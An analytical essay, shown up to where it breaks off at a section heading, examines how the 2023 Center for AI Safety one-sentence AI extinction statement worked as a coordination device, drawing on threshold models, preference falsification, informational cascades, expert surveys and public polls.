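# The One-Sentence AI Extinction Statement of 2023 as a Coordination Device

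## The statement of May 2023 and the private concern behind it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence (AI), published a one-sentence, 22-word statement. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" ought to be "a global priority", which they placed "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023) reported the same day in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it.

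Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, headed the list of signatories. Next came the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also highlighted Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and professors at Chinese universities. Signatories from outside AI science included a US congressman, a former president of Estonia, Bill Gates and the musician Grimes. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed, nor had Meta's other leaders. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the release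 was timed to coincide with a US-EU trade and technology meeting in Sweden, where politicians expected to talk about regulating AI.

The Center for AI Safety gave its reasons in a short preamble, which still appears above the sentence on its *Statement on AI Risk* page. The organisers wrote that people already discuss many risks from AI, but that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones. They wanted a succinct statement to overcome that difficulty and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously. In *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, the announcement on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, the Center hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can express without looking extreme. One reader replied by asking how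 such an obvious claim could ever have been outside it.

Both aims in the preamble rest on the assumption that a good many people already thought the risk was real but were not saying so, and neither aim is to persuade anyone that it is.

### Krueger's taboo and Hendrycks's "coming-out"

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who was then at Cambridge and later moved to the University of Montreal, had the idea for the statement. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, credited him in a tweet on the day of release, according to a CNN story carried by WRAL TechWire. On 2 February 2026, Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that he had "initiated" the statement (*Evidence*, 2026).

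In 2012 he came across deep learning in Hinton's online lectures and concluded that it might lead to superintelligent machines within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Bengio, already worried about extinction and hoping that the experts had good reasons not to be. He said he found that "nobody was really thinking about it". For most of his time in the field, the subject was taboo, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

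Krueger was describing both researchers who had never thought about extinction and researchers who had thought about it but were afraid to speak. Only the second group had a hidden opinion that signing the statement could reveal. His testimony supports the existence of both groups but doesn't show how many people were in each. He also said that he had watched more researchers become concerned over the years, which is a change of mind rather than the end of a silence.

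Krueger was also testifying as an advocate, asking Canada's politicians to help slow or pause AI development internationally. But he had given much the same account of the ridicule in 2023. On the day the statement was released, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that people used to mock Krueger for his worries about extinction. Krueger told him that scientists hesitated partly because they did not want to seem to be suggesting that AI was conscious or "doing something magic".

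Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. He said it was a common misconception, even inside the AI community, that there were only "a handful of doomers", slang for people who expect AI to end in disaster. He told O'Brien that many researchers were "silently speaking among each other".

Hendrycks, who ran the campaign, described people whose concern was private, but the most famous signatories fit that description rather badly. Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that same month that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong", and a week before the release he and two colleagues had proposed an international body for AI modelled on the UN's nuclear agency. Bengio had signed the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 appeal for a six-month halt to training systems more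 powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Hinton had left Google earlier in May so that he could speak more freely, which suggests that the job had held him back. But he had also told CNN that he had "suddenly" realised these systems were getting smarter than people, so he cannot have kept that worry secret for long.

"Coming-out" seems to describe less prominent people better. Roose reported that the sentence went first to a few high-profile experts and then reached several of the big AI companies, where some employees signed. Neither he nor Hendrycks said how many of those employees had kept quiet until then.

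### What keeps a worried person quiet

Social scientists have a term for what Krueger and Hendrycks were describing. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification, which means publicly saying something other than what one privately thinks, for fear of the social costs. For example, a job candidate might privately give AI a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction but tell the hiring panel that such talk belongs in science fiction. Silence is a milder case, as long as colleagues read it as a lack of concern.

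Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people hold a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do. A fairly mild case comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked people in the field whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. Of those who took a side, 82% thought that the field should draw more on neighbouring sciences, but respondents had guessed 53% on average.

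Preference falsification can produce pluralistic ignorance. If worried people hide their worry, each of them sees hardly anyone else worried, concludes that speaking up would isolate and harm them, and so has a reason to keep hiding it. But people don't always hold back because they misjudge what the majority thinks. Michael and colleagues wondered why researchers did so little interdisciplinary work if so many wanted it, and one of their guesses was that few knew how to do it well.

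Signing a public statement can be hard for two reasons. The first is the discomfort of endorsing words one does not fully agree with. A researcher who fears extinction but thinks a six-month pause unworkable would feel this on signing the pause letter. The second is the risk of ridicule, harm to a career, or trouble with an employer. Michael and colleagues give an everyday example of this, an early-career researcher who avoids a topic she thinks important because she expects reviewers not to value it. The second reason can apply without the first, since someone may agree with every word of a text and still be terrified of being seen to agree.

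The remaining terms, mutual knowledge and common knowledge, describe what people know about one another. Suppose that two researchers in the same laboratory both worry about extinction, and a friend tells each of them, in confidence, about the other. Each now knows that the other is worried, but not that their own worry is known, so each may expect to startle the other by raising the subject. This is mutual knowledge, in which everyone knows the fact but may not know that the others know it. If the friend had told them both together, each would have seen the other hear it. They would then have common knowledge, in which everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The preamble to the 2023 statement uses the term "common knowledge", which has a more exact technical meaning than the word "common" suggests.

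### What researchers had said in surveys

Before May 2023, the best evidence that researchers were more concerned in private than in public came from surveys, which they could answer without publicly attaching their names to their views. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts wrote in the summer of 2022 to about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". About 48% gave a probability of at least 10%, and a quarter gave zero.

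That median predates the release of ChatGPT, so the excitement around it can't explain the figure. The median was also 5% in 2016, but over those six years the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 69%. Only 17% of the people contacted replied, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. A larger survey in 2023 at least makes a fluke unlikely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, reports for comparison that among the 1,321 researchers in that survey who answered a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median was again 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

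Michael and colleagues had asked 327 active NLP researchers a blunter question in May and June 2022. Of these, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed objected to the comparison and said they would have accepted softer wording, so the number of seriously worried people was probably higher. Most of the worried were not "doomers" in Hendrycks's sense, since 23% of all respondents agreed both that a catastrophe was plausible and that the field's future effect on the world would be good. Such people might well sign a statement about a risk but want nothing to do with a movement that seemed to predict the end of the world.

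None of this measures silence directly. The surveys show what researchers thought privately, but the evidence for what they said publicly is mainly the word of people like Krueger and Hendrycks. The claim that the field misjudged its own views has even less support. On the related question of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, 58% of the NLP researchers thought it should be a significant priority for their field, and they correctly guessed that their colleagues were about evenly split. But whether AGI deserves attention is a less sensitive question than whether AI might kill everyone, and Hendrycks may still have been right about the second.

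The preamble's case for common knowledge does not depend on his being right, though. The two researchers whose friend told them separately were not mistaken about each other, and they still had reason to keep quiet. Michael and colleagues similarly argued that researchers in the field were split over AGI and knew it, and that with the survey in print "we can know that we know". But a published percentage does not identify anyone. A researcher could read that 36% of her field found a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible and still not know whether anyone in her own department did, or whether any of them would admit it.

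The surveys had reported only percentages, while the 2023 statement listed named people, each of whom had to accept the consequences of signing publicly. Hendrycks explained the brevity as a way to unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies, which addresses disagreement as an obstacle to signing. As DW pointed out, the statement leaves out how the danger would arise, how severe it is, and who should do what about it. But Krueger's colleagues had feared damage to their reputations and careers, and the statement openly refers to extinction in its fifth word. A researcher who had kept her worries to herself in April would face the same colleagues and employer in June. Why, then, would 22 words prompt people who had stayed quiet to sign?

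## How the wording made the statement easy to sign

The statement was easy to sign partly because it gave people very little to disagree with. Someone might hesitate to sign because they disagreed with the words or because they worried about being seen to sign. The Center for AI Safety could not control how a signer's colleagues or employer would react, but it did control the wording.

### What each phrase commits a signer to

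"Mitigating" a risk means making it smaller, so a signer need not think the danger can be removed altogether. Signers may also favour different ways of reducing it, such as technical research, licensing or an outright ban. Only people who think nothing will help have much reason to object to the word.

"The risk of extinction from AI" is the hardest part of the statement to accept. Signers accept that the risk exists without having to agree that it is large, so someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 70% can both sign. "From AI" covers both a system that escapes human control and a terrorist who uses an obedient system to design a virus. But "extinction" excludes most of what people worry about, such as lost jobs and propaganda, and even a disaster that killed a billion people. A careful reader has to accept that word to sign, though a hasty one can miss it, as the security expert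 Bruce Schneier later wrote that he had.

The statement says that reducing the risk should be "a global priority" rather than "the global priority", so signers don't have to rank it against other problems or promise any money. The word "global" commits them to slightly more, because it makes the risk a matter for governments as well as the companies that build AI.

"Alongside" is the vaguest word of the 22. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, David Moss wrote that it could mean that AI is just as important as the other risks, that it is in roughly the same class, or merely that it belongs in a general portfolio of risks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used a strong reading in its own press release, whose headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'* reported that the signatories thought AI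 had "as much of a possibility to cause extinction" as pandemics and nuclear war, a claim about probability that the statement did not make. So a person could sign on the weakest reading and have a much stronger one attributed to them the same day.

The last phrase, "such as pandemics and nuclear war", commits the signer to almost nothing new, since hardly anyone doubts that both are societal-scale risks. "Such as" presents them as examples, which leaves room for other risks like climate change without naming them.

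The sentence gives no probability, date, mechanism, culprit or remedy. Hendrycks had mechanisms to offer but kept them out of the text. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* quotes an email in which he described "numerous pathways" to harm, including bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* criticizes this kind of gap, arguing that extinction is "a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations".

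The statement doesn't say who is responsible for the risk, which bothered Goudarzi (2023). She wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI isn't a natural disaster like a tsunami, and suggested that if it frightens the people who make it, perhaps they should put the brakes on. A chief executive could sign the statement without addressing that suggestion. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, thought the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for the heads of the AI companies, who could stress the power of their technology without limiting what they did next.

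The Center put even its reasons for the campaign in a preamble, outside the text that people signed. DW noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the sentence. Someone who had never found it hard to talk about AI risk could sign without endorsing the preamble's claim that others did.

### One clause or thirty

Hendrycks gave two reasons for stopping at 22 words, one about readers and one about signers. He told Roose that the Center had not wanted to push a "menu of 30 potential interventions" because that "dilutes the message". He also told Fortune that with a longer text "people might object to small details".

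Adding even small details could have greatly reduced the number of signatories. Suppose that 90% of the candidates would accept any given clause, that their views on different clauses are independent, and that they sign only if they accept every clause. The share who sign a statement with *n* clauses is then 0.9ⁿ. The 22-word sentence has about three clauses: there is a risk of extinction from AI, reducing it should be a global priority, and it belongs with pandemics and nuclear war. Under these assumptions, 73% of the candidates would sign a statement with three clauses, 35% would sign one with ten, and 4% would sign one with 30.

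Objections tend to cluster, though, so the assumption that they are independent is wrong. A researcher who thinks that extinction from AI is a fantasy will probably reject every clause that depends on it, but the organiser loses only one signature. If the same tenth of the candidates objected to everything, the text could run to 30 clauses and still keep 90% of them. In an intermediate case, half of those who object to any given clause would reject everything, while the other objections would fall independently on the remaining candidates.

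| Clauses | Objections independent | Half of objectors reject everything | Same people object every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 19% | 90% |

Different clauses can also put off different people. If each of ten clauses put off a different tenth of the candidates, nobody would sign. This pattern may be more likely for remedies, since people who want licensing and people who want a ban often dislike each other's proposals.

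The arithmetic also leaves out people who would sign because of a particular clause. A lawyer might ignore a bare warning about extinction but sign a text that called for companies to be liable for harm. Some people would also sign a text despite objecting to one clause.

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes settle on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without agreeing on fundamental principles. Two judges may both rule for the tenant, one because she cares about fairness and the other because he cares about efficient contracts. The signers of the 2023 statement could likewise agree for incompatible reasons. But when Sunstein's judges disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular, whereas the Center moved away from particulars and had its signers agree on a general priority. The judges still decide the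 case, but the signers had not decided what anyone should do. Hendrycks told Fortune only that he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policies.

### Pandemics, nuclear war and the missing climate

A short text does little to help a researcher who agrees with every word but fears what her colleagues will think. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may have helped her more. In May 2023, three years after Covid-19 began to spread, few people thought it eccentric to worry about pandemics, and scientists had campaigned about nuclear weapons since 1945. Putting AI on that list makes the signer look concerned about public safety. It also offers a reply to the charge that the danger is speculative. Hendrycks used this reply in the Center for AI Safety's press release, saying that pandemics were not on the public's radar before Covid-19 either.

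This effect is plausible, but I can't tell how large it was from the wording alone, and the comparison put some people off. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher and climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice it was misleading to put AI on the same level as "climate change and pandemics". She said those were already affecting millions of people, while the risk of AI destroying humanity was "very hypothetical". The sentence doesn't mention climate change, so she had either misremembered it or filled in an item she expected to see.

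The omission of climate change also surprised a reader of *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. He thought climate was the one major risk the world was handling well. Being told that AI deserved as much attention as pandemics and nuclear war did not reassure him, because he thought the world neglected both. Another commenter worried that leaving out climate gave the statement a right-wing tinge.

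The replies were mostly tactical. One person expected a comparison with climate to draw criticism in the United States from the left, because it would seem to belittle climate change, and from the right, because it would make AI risk look equally political. Another thought that many people would refuse to treat the two as equally serious. In the clause model, "climate change" would have been one more clause, and an unusually divisive one. Bill McKibben, one of the best-known climate campaigners, signed despite the omission. When Meyer asked him whether AI might take attention away from his own cause, he answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that it might deal with one of these problems in time.

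### The pause letter and the people who signed it

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), is a natural comparison. It is roughly 600 words long and contains at least ten demands. It calls for a public and verifiable pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies do not act quickly. It also calls for the companies and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. Its seven policy measures include new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm.

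The letter was also more critical of the companies. It described them as "locked in an out-of-control race" and objected to leaving the decisions to "unelected tech leaders", so an OpenAI employee who signed would have been accusing her own managers. It also used the terms "digital minds" and "nonhuman minds", where the 2023 statement has only the plain word "AI". A researcher afraid of sounding like a science-fiction fan might well have disliked those terms.

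Anyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The Institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures, while *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) puts the number above 50,000 within two months. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors by 31 March. But according to Roose, few signatures came from the leading AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories to the extinction statement was about a hundredth as long, and the heads of three of those companies were near the top.

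Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". As Meyer pointed out, the 22-word statement hardly has more nuance, but it does not call for a pause. That demand probably mattered more to Altman than every other clause in the letter, because it would have stopped his own company's work. This is a weakness of any model that counts all clauses equally. A ten-word demand for a pause might well have lost the Center more signatures from company leaders than several paragraphs of general concern.

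Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know whether the people who signed the pause letter agreed with it. For a course paper, they sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They got 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Few of these people said they had signed because they agreed with all or even most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

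They signed anyway, mostly to get attention, though almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act, and the AI researcher Joe Kwon would have been happy with the side effects even if the moratorium failed. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said he weighed it up and found that the letter's sentiment matched his own "on average". The organisers expected this partial agreement, and wrote in their FAQs that not all signatories agreed with them "a hundred percent".

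So disliking a clause often doesn't stop someone from signing, and ten such clauses need not lose an organiser two thirds of the candidates. But Struckman and Kupiec interviewed almost entirely people who had signed, and they say their sample leaves out everyone who shared the letter's caution but rejected its solution. A shorter text might have won those people over, but the interviews can't show how many of them there were.

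The interviews also suggest that the 2023 statement dropped more than the difficult parts of the pause letter. Most of the interviewees did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. They worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power, and the Center had left these out and kept extinction. Vardi, who told Struckman and Kupiec that "Doomsday is not upon us", would have found less of what he wanted in the sentence. Struckman and Kupiec even credited the letter's concrete proposal with bringing people together. Critics of the 2023 statement also objected that it left out present harms. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute said that talk of hypothetical dangers distracted people from "the concrete harms of AI today". Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to ignore present harms and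 equally reckless to attend only to them.

It is hard to say how much of the difference between the two lists was due to the wording, because so much else had changed in two months. Hinton was still at Google in March and, as Meyer noted, was holding back from criticising any company. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May to discuss regulation. The pause letter had also made the subject more respectable, which may have made it less risky to sign the Center's statement publicly.

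The organisers and invitations also differed, and it is not clear that everyone who signed in March was invited in May. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the pause letter but not the May statement, and it is very unlikely that they found its 22 words too demanding. Some people signed both, including Bengio, whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on its draft, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward) whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed. A clean test of the wording would have offered the two texts at random to similar people in the same week.

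### The same sentence put to other people

Polls come closer to isolating the effect of the wording, because the answers are anonymous. On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the release, Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the sentence through Prolific, an online survey panel. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023) adjusted 2,407 responses to match the adult population and estimated that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When the question was about support instead, 58% were in favour and 22% opposed.

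People could agree with the statement without being very worried about AI. The most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was around 1%, although the median was 15% and a long tail of high answers raised the mean to 26%. An estimated 68% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Since 59% agreed with the statement, at least a quarter of adults agreed while hardly worrying about AI.

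Rethink Priorities followed up on why people disagreed by recruiting 1,101 new respondents and sorting the written answers of the 342 who disagreed. The most common theme, in 36% of those answers, was that other things mattered more, and many people named climate change. This theme appeared in 43% of answers from the younger half and 28% from the older half. In addition, 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, 22% said that it was not a threat yet, and only 3% mentioned science fiction. Many objected specifically to the comparison, and one wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". So the phrase that may have protected researchers from ridicule also gave the public something to disagree with. But people often invent reasons for a view they already hold, and as Rethink Priorities noted, someone who rejects the comparison may still want action on AI.

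Agreement with the sentence has been much higher in some other groups, and lower in others. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares used it in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, their survey of a Harvard audience in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was there to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the talk. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. People who choose to attend a talk on that book are not typical. But 43% of respondents had put the risk below 40% before the talk, so at least a third agreed with the sentence while holding that view.

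Kestin and Soares also cite a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, in which 70% agreed with the statement, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which only about 40% did. The student result shows that even this sentence was open to disagreement. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reports that 72% of respondents in the voter poll, conducted for the AI Policy Institute, wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Voters were therefore about as likely to support a slowdown as to agree with the statement, which proposed no remedy. Leaving out a remedy was a concession to the people the Center most wanted to sign, who worked in AI and would have been subject to it.

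None of these samples consisted of AI researchers, and no respondent had to show their answer to a colleague. The polls show how acceptable the wording was, but a worried researcher deciding whether to sign also had to consider who else would sign.

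## How early signers bring in later ones

The first person in a company to sign a warning about extinction may have to explain herself to all her colleagues, while the fiftieth probably won't. People who fully agree with a statement may therefore still wait for others to sign first, and if they all wait, nobody signs. Sociologists and economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in riots and revolutions, and their models help explain why it might matter so much who signs first.

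### How one person can stop a riot

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, when the costs and benefits depend on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person will. As a riot grows, the police are less likely to catch any one rioter, so someone who would never start a riot might join a large one. A person with a threshold of zero will riot alone, while a cautious person may wait until 80% of the crowd has joined.

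Thresholds depend on what people stand to lose as well as on what they want. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones. Similarly, a PhD student who is terrified of AI might wait for 50 signatures before signing, while a tenured professor who is only slightly worried might need two.

Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends after the first window because nobody is willing to be the second rioter. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming the full riot on a crowd of radicals and, in the second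 case, describing "solid citizens" watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share x(t) has joined by time t, then by the next round everyone whose threshold is at or below x(t) will have joined:

x(t+1) = F(x(t))

If 60% of a crowd is rioting and 70% of its members have thresholds of 60% or less, then 70% will be rioting in the next round. The process stops at an equilibrium, where F(x), the share of members with thresholds of x or less, equals x, the share already rioting. At that point, everyone who would join a crowd of the current size already has.

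The altered crowd has an equilibrium at one rioter and another at 100, since nobody would want to leave a full riot. It stops at one because it starts from zero. If one outsider had also thrown a stone, there would have been two rioters, both people with a threshold of 2 would have joined, and the riot would have spread to everyone. An organiser who recruits an early signer is trying to do much the same thing.

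Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". If an open letter on AI attracted five signatures, people in the field might be almost as worried as those in a field that produced 350. His model fits signing fairly well, because a person either signs or doesn't, and people rarely withdraw their signatures. But Granovetter took people's thresholds for joining as given, and an organiser would like to know how to lower them.

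### Where thresholds come from

Timur Kuran, an economist who studied preference falsification, tried to explain in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions had surprised almost everyone, including the people who led them. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Kuran argued that many people privately opposed these governments but hid it for as long as the opposition looked weak. He later applied the same idea to the East European revolutions of 1989.

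In Kuran's model, people weigh reputation and integrity when they decide what to say in public. Reputation means the rewards and punishments that others give them for their position, which depend on how many others take the same side. Integrity means the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. A person's threshold is the level of public support at which speaking out becomes the better choice. Those who care most have the lowest thresholds, because pretending bothers them most.

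Suppose a researcher would feel 10 units of embarrassment as the only signer of a statement, and one unit less for each additional signer. The text also includes a demand she dislikes, and endorsing it would bother her by 2 units. Staying silent about a danger she believes in would bother her by 3. With *n* other signers, signing bothers her by 10 − *n* + 2 units, so she signs once *n* reaches 9, when signing is no worse than silence. If the organiser deletes the demand, her threshold falls to 7. If she then becomes more frightened of AI and silence bothers her by 6 units, it falls to 4.

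Kuran described three changes that could help bring about a revolution. People might come to expect more support for the opposition, speaking out might become less risky or more rewarding, or private opinions might shift. He argued that a shift in opinion could make a revolution easier to start but could not start one by itself. In one of his examples, a fifth of the population privately sides entirely with the opposition, but nobody says so because going first is too risky. If this also holds for researchers, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could have frightened many of them without producing a single signature.

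Raising expectations has limits too. In another of Kuran's examples, everyone eventually joins the opposition if people come to believe it has slightly more than 20% support. But in a population with higher thresholds, no jump in expectations is large enough, and support falls back to zero. Likewise, a famous signer can't get people to sign if they think the statement is nonsense.

Kuran's model fits a revolution better than a statement in two ways. He assumed that everyone ends up publicly supporting either the government or the opposition, whereas a researcher who does not sign takes no public side, and most people will never notice. He also assumed that nobody expects their own choice to affect the outcome. That is reasonable for one person in a crowd of thousands but not for Geoffrey Hinton or Sam Altman, whose signatures could be the reason newspapers covered the statement at all.

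### Ten candidates and one early signer

An example shows how an early signer and a short text can work together. Suppose an organiser wants signatures from ten people whose thresholds are 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Nobody has a threshold of zero, so if the organiser just sends out the text, nobody signs.

If an eleventh person, an early signer, signs without waiting for anyone, the two people with thresholds of 1 follow, bringing the total to three. The next candidates need five, so signing stops there. If the organiser instead has no early signer but shortens the text, people have less to disagree with and every threshold falls by 2. The two most willing candidates then sign without waiting for anyone, but the next three need three signatures and can see only two.

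If the organiser does both, the early signer and the two most willing candidates make three signatures. The three people whose thresholds have fallen from 5 to 3 then sign, bringing the total to six. Those with new thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 sign next, making nine, and the last two bring it to eleven.

| Wording | Early signer | Total after each round | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | No | 0 | 0 |
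| Longer | Yes | 1, 3 | 3 |
| Shorter | No | 2 | 2 |
| Shorter | Yes | 1, 3, 6, 9, 11 | 11 |

The early signer alone brings in three signatures and the shorter text alone brings in two, but together they bring in eleven. An organiser who tried each separately might conclude that neither was worth the trouble.

As in Granovetter's riot example, one person's absence can change the result. If one of the two most willing candidates is away, the early signer and the other candidate provide only two signatures, and nobody else joins. The result also depends entirely on the made-up thresholds. If they ran evenly from 1 to 10, the early signer would bring in everybody even with the longer text. If every candidate needed 20 signatures, neither the short text nor the early signer would help. Nobody has measured the thresholds of AI researchers, so the example shows only that combining a short text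 with an early signer can have a much larger effect than either has alone.

### From Hinton to the laboratories

The Center for AI Safety approached people in an order that looks a lot like this kind of recruitment. Roose reported that Hinton was one of the few experts who saw the statement before it reached the laboratories.

Hinton was close to an ideal early signer because he had left Google and, as a Turing Award winner, did not need to worry about his job prospects. The laboratory employees had more to lose, because signing meant publicly associating their employer's product with human extinction. They would presumably have wanted to know who else was willing to sign.

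Roose's account does not show whether Hinton's name persuaded any of the employees. Roose gives no dates and does not say whether they saw a list of earlier signers or whether their chief executives had already agreed to sign. An organiser might also start with famous people because they attract journalists' attention. Some employees may have been happy to go first if asked.

The model so far counts every signature equally, which seems wrong for Hinton's. Kuran gave people different weights, so that an army lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. He noted that Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution, put much of his effort into winning over soldiers because he knew each one counted for more than a civilian.

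Suppose the ten candidates in the example count the early signer's name as three ordinary signatures. All ten now sign the longer text. The people with thresholds of 1 join first, which brings the weighted total to 5, and the people with thresholds of 5 follow. The number of actual signers goes 1, 3, 6, 9, 11, as it did with the shorter text, because adding 2 to the weight of the early signer's name has the same effect as taking 2 off everyone's threshold. Someone reading the finished list could not tell whether the famous name or the short wording had brought people in.

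How much a name matters also depends on who reads it. A machine-learning researcher would probably care most about Hinton's. An OpenAI employee might care more about Altman's, since it would be awkward for a company to punish someone for signing what its chief executive had signed. A climate campaigner might care more about Bill McKibben's than about Hinton's or Altman's.

### What a famous name changes

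A famous name could bring in later signers by making it less risky to sign, even if it didn't change their views on AI. Once Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed, anyone who mocked a junior signer for worrying about extinction, as people used to mock David Krueger, would also have been mocking two of the most respected people in the field.

Hinton's name could also change what people believe. A researcher who has never studied extinction risk might reason that Hinton knows more about neural networks than she does, so if he is worried, there is probably something to worry about. In 1992, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how such reasoning can spread through a whole group, which they called an informational cascade.

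Suppose a group of researchers are undecided about a claim, and each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They decide in turn whether to endorse the claim, and each can see the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. The first person follows her own evidence and signs. If the second person's evidence agrees with hers, he signs too. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin. The third person sees two signatures. Even if her own evidence points against the claim, she should put the chance that it is true at about 57%, so she signs. Because she would sign whatever her evidence, later researchers learn nothing from her signature and face the same choice she did. If the claim were false, the first two people would still both sign about 20% of the time, and the rest would follow them.

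In that example, a long list of names can rest on the judgment of two people, even though everyone is honest and nobody is afraid. The effect was probably weaker in May 2023, because Hinton had already told journalists he was worried, and anyone who trusted his judgment could have updated their views before seeing the statement. A signature from a respected colleague who had never spoken about the subject might have been more informative than his.

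Prestige is a third possibility. Some people might like to see their name on the same list as Turing Award winners and the heads of famous companies. They might sign without being worried about AI or afraid of ridicule, and might lose interest if the list grew too long to be exclusive. Famous names can also put people off. A researcher who suspected that Altman was using the statement to advertise his company might have signed more readily if he had not.

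Kuran described three roles of revolutionary leaders that roughly match these effects. Leaders show people that discontent is more common than it looks, persuade them that change would be good, and make joining more rewarding. Collecting some signatures anonymously would be one way to separate the effects. An anonymous signer risks no ridicule and gains no prestige, so if a famous name still made people more likely to sign, it would have to be changing their beliefs. The Center wanted public names, so its campaign could not provide this test.

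### Do people join when they see others joining?

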